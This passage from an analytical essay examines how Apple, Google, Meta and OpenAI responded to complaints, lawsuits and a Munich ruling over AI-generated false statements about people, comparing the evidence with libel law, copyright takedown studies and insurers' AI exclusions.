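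A regulator could in theory charge the hypothetical deployer for all $500,000 of harm, which would make the check worth paying for. But the regulator would have to decide which of millions of statements about people, including politicians, were false, and that is a dangerous power to give a government. Officials would have much less control over the content of the AI's answers if they instead required deployers to respond to complaints within a set time, keep records and publish test results.

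## What deployers changed after complaints, lawsuits and rulings

The hypothetical deployer in the last section chose the response that cost it least. Five real disputes give some idea of what companies do in practice. Most of the companies removed or restricted output, and none published measurements showing that its system had become more accurate about people.

### Apple's news summaries

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, after an AI-generated iPhone alert under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to clarify AI's role in the summaries. Press groups thought a label was not enough. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post content, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment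 apps. Its release notes, reproduced in MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025), listed those summaries as "temporarily unavailable". Other apps still had summaries, which were shown in italics.

Removing the summaries stopped the false headlines within about a month of the complaint. Readers also lost the accurate summaries, but this mattered little because their phones could still show the original headlines.

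Apple's AI notification summaries for news apps returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached ordinary users that September. The BBC had asked Apple not to bring them back, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*. Users could now choose which kinds of app to summarise. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that news and entertainment was the only option with a red warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* says users could also report a bad summary.

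It is less clear whether the summaries became more accurate. The most favourable evidence is Ryan Christoffel's 9to5Mac article *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, written about a month after the public release. He had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps in the old version, but he could not recall any in the new one and found no reports of new controversies. At the old rate, the chance of seeing no errors in four weeks would be only about 2%, so he probably did see an improvement. But he was not comparing the summaries with the original alerts, and a fluent error is easy to miss.

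Early examples from the test version were less encouraging. heise online quotes a summary of five news items that began "Cannabis smells everywhere" and ended with "smell and age intelligence". The outlet blames a basic limitation of the model, which shortens already short alerts and cannot open the article for context. Apple did not explain what it had changed.

In February 2026, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* tested how Apple's model summarised 900 ambiguous social situations. The model invented an association in 15% of them, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size. The test was about stereotypes and did not include an older version of Apple's model, so it cannot show whether headlines had improved. But it suggests that Apple's model was still adding things that were not in the text a year after the suspension.

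### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. Until late 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma generated a made-up accusation against the Republican senator and links to fake news articles. Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on 31 October 2025. Google announced the same day that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

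This was the fastest of the five responses, but it did not change the model. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and that Google said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Withdrawing Gemma from the website probably reduced the number of people who would see the accusation, but other deployers carried on using the copies they had already downloaded and built into their own products.

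Blackburn rejected Google's response in a second letter, summarised in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). According to the letter, Google had said that all large language models hallucinate and that the withdrawal sufficiently reduced the risk. Blackburn replied that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She argued that this proved the harm resulted from Google's choices and was not inevitable.

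Her argument is valid but limited. Google did have a system that handled the question properly, and it released another that did not. But one correct answer is little evidence of how often Gemini makes such errors, and safeguards that work in Google's own product may not work in a model that developers can modify. Shutting down Google's models until the company can control them, as she demands, would also remove a great deal of harmless output.

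Google's quick response to Senator Blackburn may have had more to do with who she was than with the law. She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about Gemma's false claims linking her and Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations. Starbuck's lawyers had written to Google twice that summer, and he alleges that its tools kept producing falsehoods about him for another two months. The comparison is rough because the products were different, but an ordinary person falsely accused by an AI tool should not expect an answer within hours.

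### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck sued Meta for $5 million in April 2025 because its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. The settlement in August made him an adviser to the company, according to Duffy's CNN article *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he was to work with the product policy team on political bias and on reducing hallucinations.

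Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in a joint statement with Starbuck that the company had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since engaging with him. The statement, as CNN quotes it, contains no figures. Meta declined to disclose any payment or say whether it was paying Starbuck for the advice.

Starbuck told an interviewer that his main aim was to fix the problem for everybody. Someone who has tried to get a false accusation removed could well have useful advice on handling complaints. But his role was mainly about political bias, and reducing bias would not necessarily help a builder whom the chatbot mistakes for a fraudster. The settlement also gave him influence over the product that other people defamed by the chatbot did not get. Without test results from before and after, his role is best described as a concession to him.

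Politics may also explain the terms. Duffy describes a wider shift to the right at Meta that year, including Kaplan's promotion and the end of the company's partnerships with fact-checkers. In July, President Donald Trump had signed an order forbidding the federal government to buy AI models with a partisan bias. Meta might have wanted a conservative adviser even without a lawsuit, but it probably would not have chosen this one.

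Starbuck alleges that after Meta settled with him, Google's tools repeated the accusation from the Meta case, that he took part in the Capitol riot. If he is right, that widely reported lawsuit did not lead Google to block even the same claim about him, a small sign that suing one company may not make others more careful.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal. ChatGPT had falsely described him as having been convicted in it, and in 2023 his lawyers threatened to sue. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

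Blocking Hood's name also prevents ChatGPT from explaining that he was the whistleblower. It helps only people whose names are blocked, since the model remains just as likely to make up a crime about someone else.

OpenAI also stopped blocking answers about people named David Mayer, after explaining that an internal tool had flagged the name by mistake. It did not publicly explain why it had blocked each of the other names, so the link with legal complaints is an inference, though a strong one in Hood's case.

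These blocks come closest to what critics of liability predict. Hood's threat seems to have led OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing him, which was easy to do and did not make ChatGPT more accurate.

### AI Overviews before and after the Munich ruling

The overviews about the Munich publishers improved before the court ruled. According to LG München I, similar accusations still appeared eight days after the complaint, but by the time of the judgment, new overviews warned users about the mix-up.

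This is the clearest improvement in accuracy among the five disputes, because the new overviews separated two firms that the old ones had merged. But it concerned one shop, and Google attributed the change to a revision by machine learning, which does not show whether anybody had acted on the complaint. An employee may have corrected the error, or a routine update may have changed the text by chance. The publishers benefited either way, but only a correction by an employee would be evidence that complaints lead to better checking.

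After the ruling, Google said it invested heavily in quality so that "the vast majority" of overviews were accurate, Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. By early December 2026 nobody had reported a change in how Google checks overviews against their sources. Google may prefer not to announce a new check while it is appealing, because doing so would weaken any argument that such checks are impractical.

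The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* cites an analysis for the New York Times that provides a baseline for measuring later changes. The analysis found about 91% of overviews accurate, but more than half of the accurate ones were not supported by the sources they cited. The second figure is more relevant here because the Munich court expected Google to compare overviews with their sources. If a repeat analysis finds much better support, Google has probably improved that comparison, though not necessarily because of the court.

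Publicity can lead to a similar removal without a lawsuit. For example, Google removed overviews about liver tests after The Guardian's report, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that two common questions no longer produced an overview. Google said only that it acts when overviews lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

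### Restrictions are easier to see than better checks

| Trigger | Change | Time taken | Kind of response | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC complaint to Apple | News summaries switched off, then restored with a warning | About a month, then eight months | Narrower feature, then a disclaimer | Probably some improvement, poorly measured |
| Blackburn's letter to Google | Gemma withdrawn from AI Studio | Hours | Narrower feature | None known |
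| Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta | Settlement and advisory role | Four months | Concession to one complainant | Meta claims an improvement |
| Complaints to OpenAI | Certain names blocked | Unknown | Narrower feature | None; true answers lost too |
| Publishers' complaint to Google | New text about the shop | Between 8 days and 16 weeks | Possibly better checking | Better for one firm |
| Munich ruling | None reported | Six months so far | Appeal | Unknown |

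The table supports the critics' prediction more than the supporters', but it probably understates how much checking has improved. Outsiders can see when a company removes a feature or adds a warning, but not when it adds an automatic check. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about new checks, since announcing one invites people to ask why the product did not have it before.

Haynes Boone notes that the judge in Mark Walters's case cited the "great lengths" to which OpenAI had gone to reduce hallucination as a reason to find no actual malice. That gives companies a legal reason to work on accuracy in the United States. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because people pay for reliable answers, and nothing in the case shows how much of the work it did for each.

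The larger difficulty is that AI systems were improving anyway. Assistants' answers got better between the BBC's two rounds of tests, without a court ruling to cause it. Suppose false accusations in German AI Overviews fell by 40% in the year after the Munich judgment, and by 35% in a country where no court had ruled. The judgment could then account for only about 5 percentage points of the German fall. Austria would be a good comparison because it shares the language. Even this test would fail if Google made the same change everywhere, which it might do because one system is simpler to maintain than two.

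The effects of the law and of publicity are also hard to separate. A lawsuit attracts reporters, and a company that fears bad headlines may settle a claim it expects to win. Of the triggers in the table, only the Munich judgment was a court decision, and Google had replaced the text before the court ruled.

### How libel law affects newspapers

Newspapers have been subject to libel law for much longer than AI deployers. For *Libel and the Media*, Barendt, Lustgarten, Norrie and colleagues (1997) interviewed editors, journalists and lawyers in the British media. Lawyers read newspapers' copy before publication, which is the kind of checking that supporters of liability hope for. But editors also removed passages they believed were true but doubted they could prove. The book distinguishes this direct effect from a structural one, in which journalists avoid writing about whole subjects or about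 people known to sue.

Interviews show how editors understand their own decisions, but they do not measure how many stories are lost. *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) tried to get closer to such a measure by comparing the contents of Australian and American newspapers. Australian law was considerably harder on publishers, and the American papers printed defamatory allegations more often, as one would expect if strict libel law discourages publication. But the two countries' newspapers differ in other ways too. The comparison also does not show how many of the missing Australian allegations were true, and if most were false, the law was working as intended.

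The finding about omissions probably applies even more strongly to AI. A newspaper that drops an investigation loses weeks of work and perhaps a story that would have sold the paper, so it has a reason to pay a lawyer to save the story. A chatbot's deployer has little reason to do the same for an answer, because it loses only a fraction of a cent by withholding one.

The finding about checking applies less well to AI deployers. A newspaper's lawyer can read the forty riskiest stories of the day, but a large deployer would need software to check millions of answers. Once built, that software can check every answer, so the cost per answer may eventually be much lower than a newspaper's. The British interviews also predate the 2013 reforms, which made English libel law easier on publishers.

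### Wrongful removals under copyright law

Copyright law gives better evidence about what happens when a company can avoid liability by removing whatever someone complains about. In the United States, a service that hosts or links to other people's material keeps its protection if it promptly removes items after a copyright holder's notice. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied about 108 million removal requests from a six-month period in 2013, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. In a random sample of about 1,800 requests, 4.2% targeted material that clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Altogether, 28.4% of the sample raised clear questions about their validity.

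These rates measure doubtful requests rather than wrongful removals. Services reject some requests, and a doubtful request can still concern a genuine infringement.

Two small experiments tested how online services respond to flawed complaints. For the *Multatuli Project* (2004), Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom placed a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained about it in the name of an invented society. Seven providers removed the text. In *Intermediary Liability in India* (2011), Rishabh Dara sent seven online services flawed notices under Indian rules that also covered defamation, and six removed more than the law required. The samples are tiny, so with seven removals out of ten, the true share among similar providers could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. But the researchers knew the complaints were bad,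 so these removals were certainly mistakes.

AI deployers have the same incentive, since hiding a summary is cheaper than investigating a complaint. They are also less likely to face a protest from someone who wants the material back, as they might after removing a person's web page. Nobody owns a chatbot's answer about a businessman's fraud conviction, and future readers will not know that it is missing. In other respects, the problem is worse for copyright. Most of the requests in the American study came from automated systems that send them in bulk, while a person complaining about a libel usually has to describe a particular falsehood. Hiding an AI summary also leaves the newspaper reports it drew on online, so a wrongful removal does less damage than deleting the only copy of a text.

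A deployer could repeat the Dutch experiment on its own complaints team. A colleague would send the team denials of well-documented convictions, mixed with genuine complaints, and count how many accurate summaries the team permanently hides.

### What insurers have done

Many American businesses have a general liability policy that covers libel as "personal and advertising injury". Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One of them removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a firm with that exclusion would itself have to pay for libel by its chatbot but would still be insured if a customer slipped in its shop. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for use in professional and directors' liability policies, that removes cover for claims connected with almost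 any use of AI.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. Interest in such exclusions was still growing in July 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal. The exclusions are optional, so their existence does not show how many deployers have lost their cover, and a company that runs a chatbot would need to read its own policy to know whether it is covered.

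Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI errors, and some do look at oversight. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it. The arrangement gives the deployer a reason to have its system tested and to notice when it deteriorates. But a chatbot that has always made the same share of errors is performing as expected, so this type of cover may not help with an ordinary false accusation.

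The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that appeared the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard, which includes tests for hallucinations. Requiring an audit is a step towards basing premiums on how well a deployer oversees its AI. There is little public evidence of how much a deployer saves on its premium by checking more, and insurers have seen too few AI libel claims to calculate a discount with much confidence.

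A deployer that pays the same insurance premium however careful it is gains little from preventing claims. An exclusion makes the deployer pay for its own errors, which encourages care in a large company but could bankrupt a small one after a single verdict. A premium based on audits would avoid both problems, but it would reflect only the claims that people actually bring. In the last section's example, the check cost $150,000 a month, prevented $250,000 of harm and saved $100,000 in claims. An insurer could therefore offer a discount of about $100,000 a month for using it, and the deployer would still have to pay the other $50,000.
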